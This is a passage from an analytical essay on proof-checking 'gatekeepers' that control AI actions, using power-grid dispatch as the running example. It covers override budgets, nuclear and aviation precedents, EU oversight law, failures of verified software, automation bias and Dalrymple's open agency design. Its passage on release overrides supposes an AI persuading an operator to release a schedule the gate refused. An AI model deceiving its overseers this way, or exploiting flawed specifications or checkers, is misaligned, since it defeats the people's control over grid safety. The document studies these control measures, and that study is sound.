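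The ban applies only to the AI, so an employee could still send the same message. Kolly and Segerie describe a similar case at CERN. If an AI might interfere with the experiments there, verification would keep it away even without a complete theory of physics, while the physicists could carry on. This separation works as long as people do most of the work. If AI handled most of an economy's correspondence, purchasing and planning, a gate that failed closed would block much of the activity that nobody can model.

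The gate also can't show that silence is less risky, since it has no model of the households in either case. Failing closed therefore assumes, without proof, that inaction is the safe choice.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board. Such a gate needs no model of biology, because it only compares each request with a list. But it blocks every sequence the board hasn't considered, including harmless ones, so how much it blocks in practice depends on how quickly the board works.

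Ignorance can therefore shrink or enlarge a gate's authority, depending on how people define its remit. If the remit is a list of commands, such as changing a generator's output, the gate has no authority over anything else, but a remit defined by consequences, such as a ban on any action that might injure someone, covers every action whose consequences are unknown. Dalrymple's ceiling on harm is defined by consequences, so an operator who wanted a narrow gate would also have to list the commands it applies to.

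An operator can also restrict an AI's influence on people without modelling those people. The operator could write four messages in advance and let the AI choose one, which would leave it very little room to manipulate anyone. For some technical problems, Ammann suggests going further by requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. A commenter extends this to a limit on the total amount of information people receive from an AI, but nobody knows what limit would be safe. Even the choice of when to send a message conveys some information.

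### How AI changes the limit

Dickson doubted that AI would help with modelling in time. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, so adding human-level AI systems might not make a decisive difference, and superhuman ones would come too late. Ammann replied that AI could help people write formal models much as it already helped them write software, by suggesting components, searching the scientific literature, and finding cases where a model gives surprising results.

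The clearest measurements since then concern proofs about code. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write both code and a proof that it was correct, it succeeded in 82% of cases with the verification language Dafny, 44% with Rust and 27% with Lean. These figures are weak evidence of whether AI can write an accurate model of a hospital or a housing market, because in such tests somebody has already written down what the code should do.

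AI should help most where systems are hard to model because they have many parts. It can read thousands of equipment manuals, turn them into equations and update the model when someone installs new solar panels. Ammann's 2026 thesis leaves open how fast such modelling will spread beyond cybersecurity. AI may also help scientists settle disputes and design better measurements, which would make it possible to model some new fields formally. But AI has no obvious way to stop people reacting to a forecast, and a market full of AI traders that read each other's forecasts might become harder to predict.

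Human auditing may become a tighter limit than what can be modelled formally. Kolly and Segerie describe a plan in which people check the world model line by line, but an AI could produce lines far faster than anyone could read them. If auditors only sampled the model, it could cover much more of the world, but the gate would depend on parts no person had examined.

Better models would affect the two kinds of gate in opposite ways. If engineers learned to predict how households respond to messages, the gate that failed closed could approve many of the messages it now blocks. The operator of the dispatch-only gate would have a new reason to make the AI submit its messages for approval, because there would be a model to check them against.

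## When people may overrule the gate

People can overrule a gatekeeper with a stop override, which halts an action the gate approved, or a release override, which allows an action the gate refused. If a grid operator stops the AI's schedule, the backup controller takes over and electricity probably costs more that day. If the operator releases a refused schedule, the grid runs without the proof that the gate was built to require.

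### Stopping an approved action

Stopping is safe only if the system has a safe way to stop, and a grid under load may not have one. Suppose an approved schedule shuts down one power station at 2 p.m. and brings another up to full output five minutes later. If an operator freezes the schedule at 2:02, the grid will be short of power for much longer than the certificate assumed. The proof applies only if the whole schedule runs. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they removed code from servers that were working.

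One remedy is a stop button that switches the system to a backup plan instead of freezing it. The plan would already have been checked, like the one Mehmood and colleagues' design keeps ready. A stop would then cost money, but the guarantee would still hold. However, the verifier would have to prove that the backup could take over at any minute of the day, which would rule out some schedules that are safe only if nobody interrupts them.

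### A budget for releases

A release adds a risk that the certificate doesn't cover. Let r be the probability that operators release a refused action on a given day, and h the chance that a released action overloads a line. For the grid in the worked example:

P(overload in a day) ≤ 0.00244 + r × h

If operators release an action with probability 0.01 a day, or about once every 100 days, and one release in five causes an overload, the bound rises from 0.00244 to 0.00444. If they do it twice as often, the bound rises to 0.00644, which exceeds the limit of 0.005 even if the gate works perfectly. The limit allows at most about one release every 78 days.

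The one-in-five figure is an assumption. The schedule that the gate refused earlier had a bound of only 1.54%, but operators may release actions in emergencies that the model doesn't cover, where nobody can calculate the risk. A cautious specification would assume that every release causes an overload and allow one about every 13 months. Other uncertainties use the same margin. If the operator has already used 0.002 of it to rely on the gas company, even the one-in-five assumption allows only about one release a year.

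The specification therefore needs an override budget, a limit on how often people may release refused actions. A verifier can't prove how often a tired operator will release them, but the gate can count the releases. With four releases a year, the average daily risk bound would be about 0.46%, just under the 0.5% limit, but the risk on the day of a release could be 20%, or 40 times the limit. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether the limit applies to each day or to the average.

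A fixed number of releases also creates a problem when the budget runs out, because the fifth emergency of the year may be the worst. If the gate blocks the fifth release, the average stays within the limit, but the people affected that day may be harmed. If it allows the release, the limit no longer holds. A reasonable compromise might be to require a more senior person's approval and suspend any claim to meet the limit until engineers find out why operators needed so many releases.

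The budget counts the harm that releases cause but not the harm they prevent. If the backup controller has a 50% chance of causing a blackout and the refused schedule has a 20% chance, releasing the schedule is safer. To count the prevented harm, the gate would need a model of the emergency, but the emergencies that call for a release are often missing from its model.

### Emergency departures at nuclear plants

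US nuclear plants must follow technical specifications, the detailed limits and procedures attached to their licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once allowed no departures from them. NRC (1982) proposed changing this, citing the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there had needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks of water under nitrogen pressure, to keep the nitrogen out of the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this during licensing, and the specifications prohibited it. The NRC also pointed out that emergency procedures can conflict when several pieces of equipment fail, and that a routine test might fall due during an accident and distract the crew.

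The resulting rule is 10 CFR 50.54(x), available in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. It lets a plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that nobody of lower rank may approve it. Commissioner Gilinsky had argued for a senior operator in 1982 because he understood that ordinary reactor operators weren't trained or tested on the reasons for the specifications.

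A review group had recommended that the most senior NRC staff available also agree to any departure. The NRC rejected this because it would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, whose staff on site might not be qualified to decide. The proposal instead required the plant to notify the NRC, in advance if there was time. The NRC would review each case afterwards and take enforcement action only if the plant had acted unreasonably.

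This right applies only when waiting is dangerous. A plant with more time can apply to amend its licence, and the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* sets out a separate process for temporary breaches that nobody anticipated. A grid gatekeeper could work the same way, with operators using the release override only when there is no time to ask for an exception or correct the specification.

The nuclear rule sets conditions for each release but doesn't limit the number of releases. The NRC expected plants to use it rarely, and admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify. A grid operator who copied the rule would still have to estimate r from past releases before putting it in a certificate.

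### Pilots and automatic controls

The landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows what can happen when nobody can override an interlock. The interlock was there to keep the aircraft's reverse thrust and ground spoilers (panels that reduce the wings' lift) from operating in flight. Reverse thrust required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear. The spoilers required either the same load or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides.

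The pilots banked into a crosswind in heavy rain, so the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the runway. The left wheels followed nine seconds and about 755 metres later. During those nine seconds, the crew tried the wheel brakes and reverse thrust, but neither worked, and they could not override the lock on the spoilers and reverse thrust. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

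The interlock worked as its designers intended. They had treated weight on both landing gears as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and that test failed when the aircraft came down on one side. A release override might have given the crew several hundred more metres of braking. But the crew would have been the ones using it, and the investigators put most of the blame on them for landing too fast and with too much tailwind when they could have abandoned the landing.

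Engineers designing the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had to deal with pilots who might overrule a correct decision by accident. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. His aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system took over and saved it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

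Pilots insisted on final authority, so an early test version let them override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the testers found that moving the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. They then locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can switch the system off by pressing a paddle on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. These changes make it much harder to override the system by mistake.

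NASA (2009) ranks "prevent collisions" third among the system's design criteria, after avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them, which may explain the order. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of unnecessary recoveries. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that earlier research had not dealt sufficiently with unnecessary interventions, and proposes a controller that adapts to flight conditions to avoid them.

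Auto GCAS can avoid most false alarms by waiting until the last moment, when a crash is almost certain. A grid gatekeeper can't wait like that, because it has to refuse schedules that would probably turn out fine. A schedule with a bound of 1.54% would run without an overload at least 98% of the time, if the model is right. An operator who released such a schedule every day for a month would have at least a 63% chance of seeing no overload, and might conclude the gate was too cautious.

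### Bypassing a plant's interlocks

Chemical plants have more experience with routine overrides, because technicians have to switch off safety functions to test and repair them. Plants commonly protect the bypass switch with a key or password, limit how long a bypass can last, and keep a log. The current edition of IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough.

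Those other measures can make a large difference. The earlier tank's safety function cut bursts from one every five years to one every thousand. If technicians bypass that function for 1% of the year, or less than four days, its average chance of failing when needed rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The function then no longer qualifies as SIL 2, and the tank would burst about once every 330 years. If an operator watches the pressure during the bypass and would fail to respond one time in ten, the average falls to about 0.6%, which is SIL 2 again, and the tank would burst about once every 840 years.

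A grid operator could do something similar by holding extra reserve or sending engineers to a substation before releasing a refused schedule. If this cut the chance of an overload from one in five to one in 20, the budget would allow a release about every 20 days instead of every 78.

### Who should be able to release an action

The best practical argument for a release override is that nobody can foresee every emergency, as the specifications at Three Mile Island showed. Another argument is legitimacy, since a specification records what some people decided in the past, and the people it affects may have good reason to want something else today. In a heatwave, a government might prefer to risk damaging a transformer than to leave thousands of homes without power for cooling. A limit on line loading can't settle that choice, and voters can hold a minister, but not a proof checker, responsible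 for it.

On the other hand, an attacker who can't get a false proof past the checker may find it easier to threaten or deceive a shift manager. The AI could also deceive the manager. It will often know more about the grid than the operator does, and it can explain convincingly why a schedule the gate refused is safe. The gate was supposed to let people use the AI without trusting it, but an operator who releases a schedule on the AI's advice is trusting it.

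Time pressure makes this worse. HSE's one-in-ten failure rate for operators applies to a known hazard with a planned response, and deciding whether to overrule a proof-checking system in an emergency is probably harder.

An operator could partly address this problem by allowing releases only for actions that people devised themselves. The AI would then gain nothing directly by arguing for its own refused schedules. At Three Mile Island, this rule would still have let the crew isolate the accumulators. The rule would fail when only the AI could produce a workable plan, which will become more common as grids get more complicated and fewer people practise running them. Requiring two people to agree, using measurements that don't come through the AI, would help in those cases but take longer.

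Dalrymple wanted groups of stakeholders to make "go/no-go decisions" about new deployments. Their involvement could give a gatekeeper more legitimacy before it starts work, but a committee can't meet in the few minutes before a line overloads. Dalrymple's open agency design also includes time limits and ways to reverse decisions, which could reduce how much depends on a single override.

### Human oversight in EU law

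Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

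The Act classifies AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Its duties for such listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, it postponed the duties to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

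Article 14 clearly supports a stop override for an AI that plans grid schedules, because an operator who rejects a schedule is overriding the AI's output. It is less clear whether the article requires a release override. If the gate is itself a high-risk AI system, its refusal is an output that people must be able to override. But a short proof checker that follows rules written entirely by humans may not count as AI under the Act. In that case, a grid company could probably install a gate with no release override and still comply with Article 14, as long as people could stop the planner safely.

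### Final authority in a small domain

A gate that nobody may overrule has final authority over whatever it covers, even if that is only one grid's dispatch commands. Suppose that on a freezing night every available schedule exceeds the limit of 0.005 and the backup controller can't meet demand. Without a release override, the people who chose that limit have already decided that customers will lose their heating. The engineers in the control room can't reverse that decision, even though they can see the weather and the people who chose the limit couldn't. A gate that covers much more might have less power if a court or an elected government could overrule it quickly.

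Final authority can also stay with another local system. Under the newer US reactor rules in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may adjust its output to follow demand only if an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse unsafe demands. If a grid gatekeeper approved a schedule that relied on such a reactor, the plant's operator or automatic system could still refuse the reactor's part. The grid's world model would have to allow for that refusal, but its gate would have no authority to prevent it.

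Override rights can also grow. Paragraph (dd) of the US nuclear rule lets a plant depart from its specifications in a national security emergency to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated. Congress or the president can establish such an emergency. This release override serves purposes other than the plant's safety. A similar clause in a grid's specification would let a government set the proof aside for reasons its authors had never considered.

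The more a gate controls, the harder it is to find the right person to hold the override. A nuclear plant has senior operators who know the equipment and the reasons for its limits, but nobody knows a whole economy that well. A government could leave releases to local operators, each with a separate gate. If 100 operators each had a 0.01 probability of releasing an action on a given day, there would be one release a day on average. If one release in five were harmful, harm would occur about every five days. The government could reduce the number of releases by having a single office decide them all, but officials there could then exempt favoured companies from rules that bound everyone else.

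## How much trust a proof of safety deserves

When the grid's gatekeeper approves a schedule, it has established that, in the modelled grid and starting from the measured state, the chance of a line exceeding its rating within 24 hours is at most 0.00244. People in the control room would soon shorten this to "the schedule is safe". That leaves out the model, the specification and the remaining risk, and anyone who hears only the short version may give the gatekeeper more authority than its proof supports.

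### How the claim gets shorter

In *Lean*, a March 2026 talk, de Moura (2026) described an AI that had rewritten zlib, a program for compressing files, in the proof language Lean and then proved the new version correct. The slides summed this up as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The actual theorem, shown in slides from May, is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes). This guarantee is useful, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller.

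In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that the work uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. The headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) said Claude did this "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled computer. They concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet that standard and still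 return wrong answers.

Specialists also simplify what a proof guarantees. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes formal verification as a guarantee that systems "behave exactly as intended", though it then limits the guarantee to certain security properties. A proof checker can check a program against a specification, but it can't check whether the specification matches what people intended.

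Shortening the certificate's claim to "proven safe" changes how people judge an operator who disagrees with the gate. Suppose an operator suspects that an approved schedule will let the voltage rise too far, as it did in Spain. The certificate doesn't cover that risk. If the operator stops the schedule and nothing goes wrong, the company has spent more that day because someone overruled a "proven safe" plan. If the operator lets it run and the lights go out, they can use the approval as an excuse. The operator therefore has a good reason to defer to the gate even on risks it didn't check.

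People shorten refusals in the same way. The schedule the gate refused with a bound of 1.54% may well have been within the limit. But once people call it "unsafe", a manager who releases it looks reckless, even if the backup controller is more dangerous that night.

The same pressure can reach companies that have no gate. A workshop on AI in national security and critical infrastructure took up the idea that formal methods "can potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on AI systems (*Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*, Idaho National Laboratory, 2026). If people repeat that claim without "potentially," a utility that declines to install a gate appears to be turning down a guarantee. Its regulator or insurer might then insist on a gate, extending the gatekeeper's reach to a company that had sound technical reasons to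 wait.

### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical equipment. Its promoters advertised the design simply as mathematically proven. Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to market the technology, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that the claims about proof were misleading. The ministry contested the case, but Charter went into liquidation before a court heard it.

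Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who recounts the dispute in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), shows that those who did the proofs had been more careful than those who advertised them. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, had used a proof assistant to connect VIPER's top-level specification to more detailed descriptions of the design, but the proofs did not extend to the circuit itself. Cohn warned that such a proof relates one description of a chip to another and can't cover the physical chip. Reviewers working for NASA later concluded that VIPER had not received a complete formal verification.

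No court decided how much a seller must prove before calling a product proven. A company that sold a grid gatekeeper would face the same question, and a contract that spelled out the model and the specification would protect both sides better than one that just called the gatekeeper "safe".

### What a proof can establish about a machine

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for proofs about programs because they are so long and tedious. Programs also keep changing, and they saw no reason to expect a modified program to be easier to verify than the original.

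Experience supported the second argument for a long time. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that seL4, a verified operating-system core of 8,700 lines, needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and that re-verifying it after one feature was added took about a person-year. Donaldson had left formal methods for randomised testing because proofs were hard to scale, but returned after finding that AI models of late 2025 were much better at writing them. Nobody has to read these proofs, because a program checks them. ARIA now funds Donaldson's Keystone project, which aims to build verified software for running large language models.

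That largely answers the complaint that nobody reads the proofs. But a machine can't check whether the specification matches what people want, so checking it may still require the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought essential.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a particular machine, where a component may overheat or a wire may break. Fetzer concluded that no proof could guarantee what the machine would do, because evidence about physical things comes only from experience. Several prominent verification researchers replied angrily that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field.

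The logician Jon Barwise took a middle position in 1989, arguing that a proof of correctness concerns a mathematical model of the computer, just as an engineer's calculation concerns a model of a bridge. Both are useful if the model is good, and the mistake is to confuse the model with the thing itself. This seems right, and it considerably weakens Fetzer's objection, since people rely on bridges even though steel isn't a mathematical object. But engineers have long experience of how far real bridges depart from the calculations, while most of the comparable experience with verified software is recent.

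### Where verified systems have failed

Some of the earliest good evidence concerns CompCert, a verified compiler. Compilers translate programmers' code into machine instructions, and a faulty one can put errors into a correct program. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues reported finding 325 bugs in various compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards recount in *The HACMS program* (2017) that CompCert's bugs were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. Its verified middle section showed none of the errors that the testers found in every other compiler, even after tests that used about six years of processor time.

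In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs over more than eight months. None was in the verified protocols that keep the copies consistent, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right and have many bugs in unverified systems.

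Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. When one server restarted after a crash, it treated a temporary failure to open a file as proof that the file didn't exist, and then answered requests without the data saved there. A grid gatekeeper needs similar code to read its meters and send its commands, and no theorem about power flows would rule out such a mistake.

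Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One tool could accept an incorrect program if it was interrupted at the wrong moment, so it did not fail closed. The last two bugs were in specifications. To demonstrate one of them, the researchers changed only seven lines of code to disable a server's protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known their specification didn't cover repeated requests. Someone told only that the server was "verified" would probably have assumed that it did.

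The most impressive success is the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran until 2017. At the start, professional hackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Engineers then rebuilt its software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message from a sender without the right credentials. The hackers got six weeks with the full source code and couldn't break in.

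In the next, harder test, the engineers added an unverified camera program to the quadcopter and gave the hackers complete control of that part of the computer. The hackers destroyed the camera program during a flight, but the verified core kept them away from the flight controls. They also failed to break out of the same kind of compartment on a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. In 2021, DARPA invited anyone at a hacking convention to try, and no one succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine.

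Fisher and colleagues assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle. They had no proof that the quadcopter wouldn't hit a tree. Dickson's objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that today's drones don't come with proofs that they cannot crash, is therefore compatible with the success of HACMS. The programme proved narrower properties, and those held. It also led to calls for wider use, and its leaders hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher credits the programme with prompting a clause in a US defence act that ordered the Pentagon to study such methods.

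More recent cases mostly follow the older pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, reports in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) that the maker had advertised its main library, libcrux, as "formally verified" and as offering "the highest level of assurance".

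Cryspen, which makes verified libraries, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that such libraries can have bugs and need testing as much as any others. In its experience, the bugs appear in unverified parts such as interface code, not in large verified components. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) disputes that the verified parts are free of bugs. Symbolic Software had by then counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (starting assumptions that let a checker accept false conclusions).

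The checker can also be faulty. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean marking a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, according to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), and the developers have since fixed it. Lean's proofs can be exported to independent checkers, so a gatekeeper could require each proof to pass two checkers written by different programmers. That would take little extra effort, but both checkers would still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

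### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A wrong statement can be hard to spot. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false version of this claim, with 51 as the answer, and asked it to write the claim in Lean. The translator made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became a true theorem that could be validly proved.

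*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) takes this example from *FaithformBench* (2026), which uses the term "silent correction" for translating an invalid claim into a true formal statement. All the specially trained translators in that study did this, and the ones best at translating correct claims did it most.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a system that translates students' proofs. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but about 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). One common cause was that the system kept adjusting a student's faulty step until Lean accepted it. If an AI did the same to a grid operator's confused safety rule, it would produce a formal rule that the operator had never meant, with no sign that there had been a problem.

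Putting two phrases in the wrong order can make a rule so weak that everything passes it. An engineer may want the grid to have one reserve station big enough to replace any station that fails. In the wrong order, the rule becomes "for every station, there is a station at least as big". Every grid passes, because each station is as big as itself. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example of this mistake, in a theorem about the maximum of a continuous function, and warns that such errors are especially likely to persist because the faulty statement can still be proved.

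These failures are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Lean accepted 89.5% of the advanced mathematical statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. In another test, AI-written models of real software scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on matching the software's behaviour. Asked to model one particular program, Claude produced something close to a textbook design that the program was based on, which passed every check despite having little to do with the code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the figures come from other people's research.

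A gatekeeper depends on AI to help write its world model and specification, so these error rates matter more than the rate of false proofs. The rates come from mathematics and software, where experts can at least agree on what the right statement would have been. They would have no agreed statement to check a specification of social harm against.

### Whether people would notice

Human auditors and operators are supposed to catch what the proof misses, but experiments on automation bias suggest that they often won't.

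In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

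Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect among professionals who read breast X-rays. Twenty readers examined 60 cases on which a computer had marked possible cancers, and 19 others examined the same cases without the marks. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the computer had got wrong. Where the computer had marked nothing, readers who used it detected 21% of the cancers, compared with 46% for readers who did not. The readers using the computer apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance, as an operator might take the absence of a refusal.

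Neither experiment involved formal proofs, so they can't show whether the word "proved" makes the bias stronger. It plausibly would, because operators can't find a fault by rereading a machine-checked certificate, and they get no practice in doubting a gate that is right for years. Researchers could test this by giving grid operators the same flawed approvals, worded as "proven safe" for one group and "overload risk at most 0.24% in 24 hours; voltage not checked" for another. If the second group caught more of the faults, control rooms could use the more specific wording to help keep operators from trusting the gate beyond what it has proved.

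### Putting the doubt where people can find it

Defenders of formal methods can accept nearly all of this and still say a proof is worth having, because it shows people where to look for remaining flaws. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that after a proof, an attacker can no longer exploit a mismatch between the program and its specification, only a mismatch between the specification and the world.

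The study by Fonseca and colleagues supports this argument. The faulty interface components were typically only a few hundred lines long. Once the researchers knew that, they wrote tests aimed at those components, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Searching a whole unverified system for the same number of bugs would have been much harder.

The advantage shrinks as the specification grows. Fisher and colleagues observe that a compiler is correct if the code it produces behaves like the code it was given. That specification takes one sentence. An operating-system core needs a longer one, because nobody can describe its correct behaviour so briefly. A limit on overloaded lines is closer in length to the compiler's specification. If the gate's remit spread to hospitals, prices and research, trust would still be concentrated in the specification, which would be too long for any one group to audit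 well.

Better tools could help with the auditing, which Ammann's revised programme at ARIA treats as increasingly important. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that on benchmark problems, developers made fewer mistakes when a system worked with them to make their intentions explicit, though scaling this up remains an open problem. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running a model and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. A grid operator could do this by feeding past schedules into the world model and checking the predicted flows against the meter readings.

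Fonseca and colleagues also tested specifications by breaking the program and checking whether verification still succeeded. For a gatekeeper, engineers could submit schedules they know to be dangerous, including one that protects a line by cutting off a hospital. Any that it approved would expose a gap in the specification or the model. If the gatekeeper refused all of 300 schedules drawn at random from a large collection of known hazards, the engineers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 1% of that collection. That figure would not apply to hazards missing from the collection, so hospitals, operators of neighbouring grids and others who could be harmed should help compile it.

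## The open agency architecture and a world of many powers

Somebody has to decide which plans a gatekeeper should receive, whose wishes go into its specification, and who carries out the plans that pass. Dalrymple's open agency architecture of December 2022 included these jobs in a single design built around the gatekeeper. The design was meant for the whole world, and it was compatible with two very different ideas of how much the finished system would control.

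### Drexler's division of labour

Dalrymple took the name "open agency" and many of the underlying ideas from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that people should think of advanced AI as a range of services that perform tasks, because the AI systems engineers build are quite unlike minds. *The Open Agency Model* (2023), also by Drexler, described how such services could take on large projects.

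Suppose a country needs a new power line. A single AI agent could pick the route, buy the materials, direct the construction and report on its own progress, and nobody else might learn the reasons for its choices. In an open agency, several models propose routes, others criticise them, and people choose between the plans. People reject most proposals, and a badly explained one is likely to be among them. Separate systems then do the work in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Auditing systems compare the results with the plan so that people can revise it.

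Drexler separates the roles, but a very powerful model could fill any of them. The arrangement suits long projects that need many skills. Drexler thought a single agent could drive a car or play a board game efficiently and without causing trouble.

Many plans for safe AI had assumed that a safe system would need enough power to suppress unsafe ones everywhere. Drexler thought people could make catastrophic goals unachievable without any dominant agent, though this might require human coordination that is hard to achieve. Drexler's model doesn't require proofs, so a dangerous plan could still get past the critics if it was persuasive enough. Dalrymple's main addition to the model was a verifier.

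### From people's wishes to a deployed policy

The 2022 plan, which Dalrymple posted as davidad, has ten connected parts. If a group of governments wanted AI to protect the world from engineered pandemics, an agenda-setting system would first help their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes to negotiate over.

AI services called modellers then draft the world model from scientific data, and experts review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers look for events that the current model allows but that would astonish an expert, because such events may reveal a mistake. A version-control system records who has approved each part, who has deferred to whom, and where the experts have agreed to disagree.

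Other services, called elicitors, help each government express its wishes in the model's formal language. Some search for outcomes that satisfy every written wish but people would hate. For example, they might find that a policy could stop infections by confining everyone at home forever, and the governments could then add a rule against it.

Next, a learning algorithm searches for policies that perform well in the model, trying different weightings of the governments' wishes. A verified simulator finds ways each policy could go badly wrong, and the algorithm trains on those cases. The verifier then tries to prove limits on how far a policy could violate the governments' wishes under every distribution in the credal set.

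A bargaining solver chooses among the policies. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple proposed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback. The fallback is a "random dictator" lottery, which picks one party to choose among the plans that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence.

Suppose two governments score three plans by how much they would gain compared with having no superintelligence. Plan A is worth 10 to the first government and 2 to the second, plan B is worth 7 to each, and plan C is worth 2 and 10. A random dictator would be equally likely to choose A or C, so the fallback is worth 6 on average to each government. Plan B gives both more than that, while A and C each give one government less, so the solver picks B. If B were worth only 5 to each, both would do better drawing lots between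 A and C. That may be why Dalrymple wanted a source of random numbers that anyone could verify.

The governments then review reports on the chosen policy and on what would probably happen without it. They might decide by weighted majority vote whether to deploy the policy.

The deployed policy works at a high level of abstraction, setting goals for narrow agents that each do one small job, such as writing a program, moving a robot arm or talking to a patient. Many separate systems estimate the state of the world from sensor data, which makes it harder for any one of them to mislead the policy.

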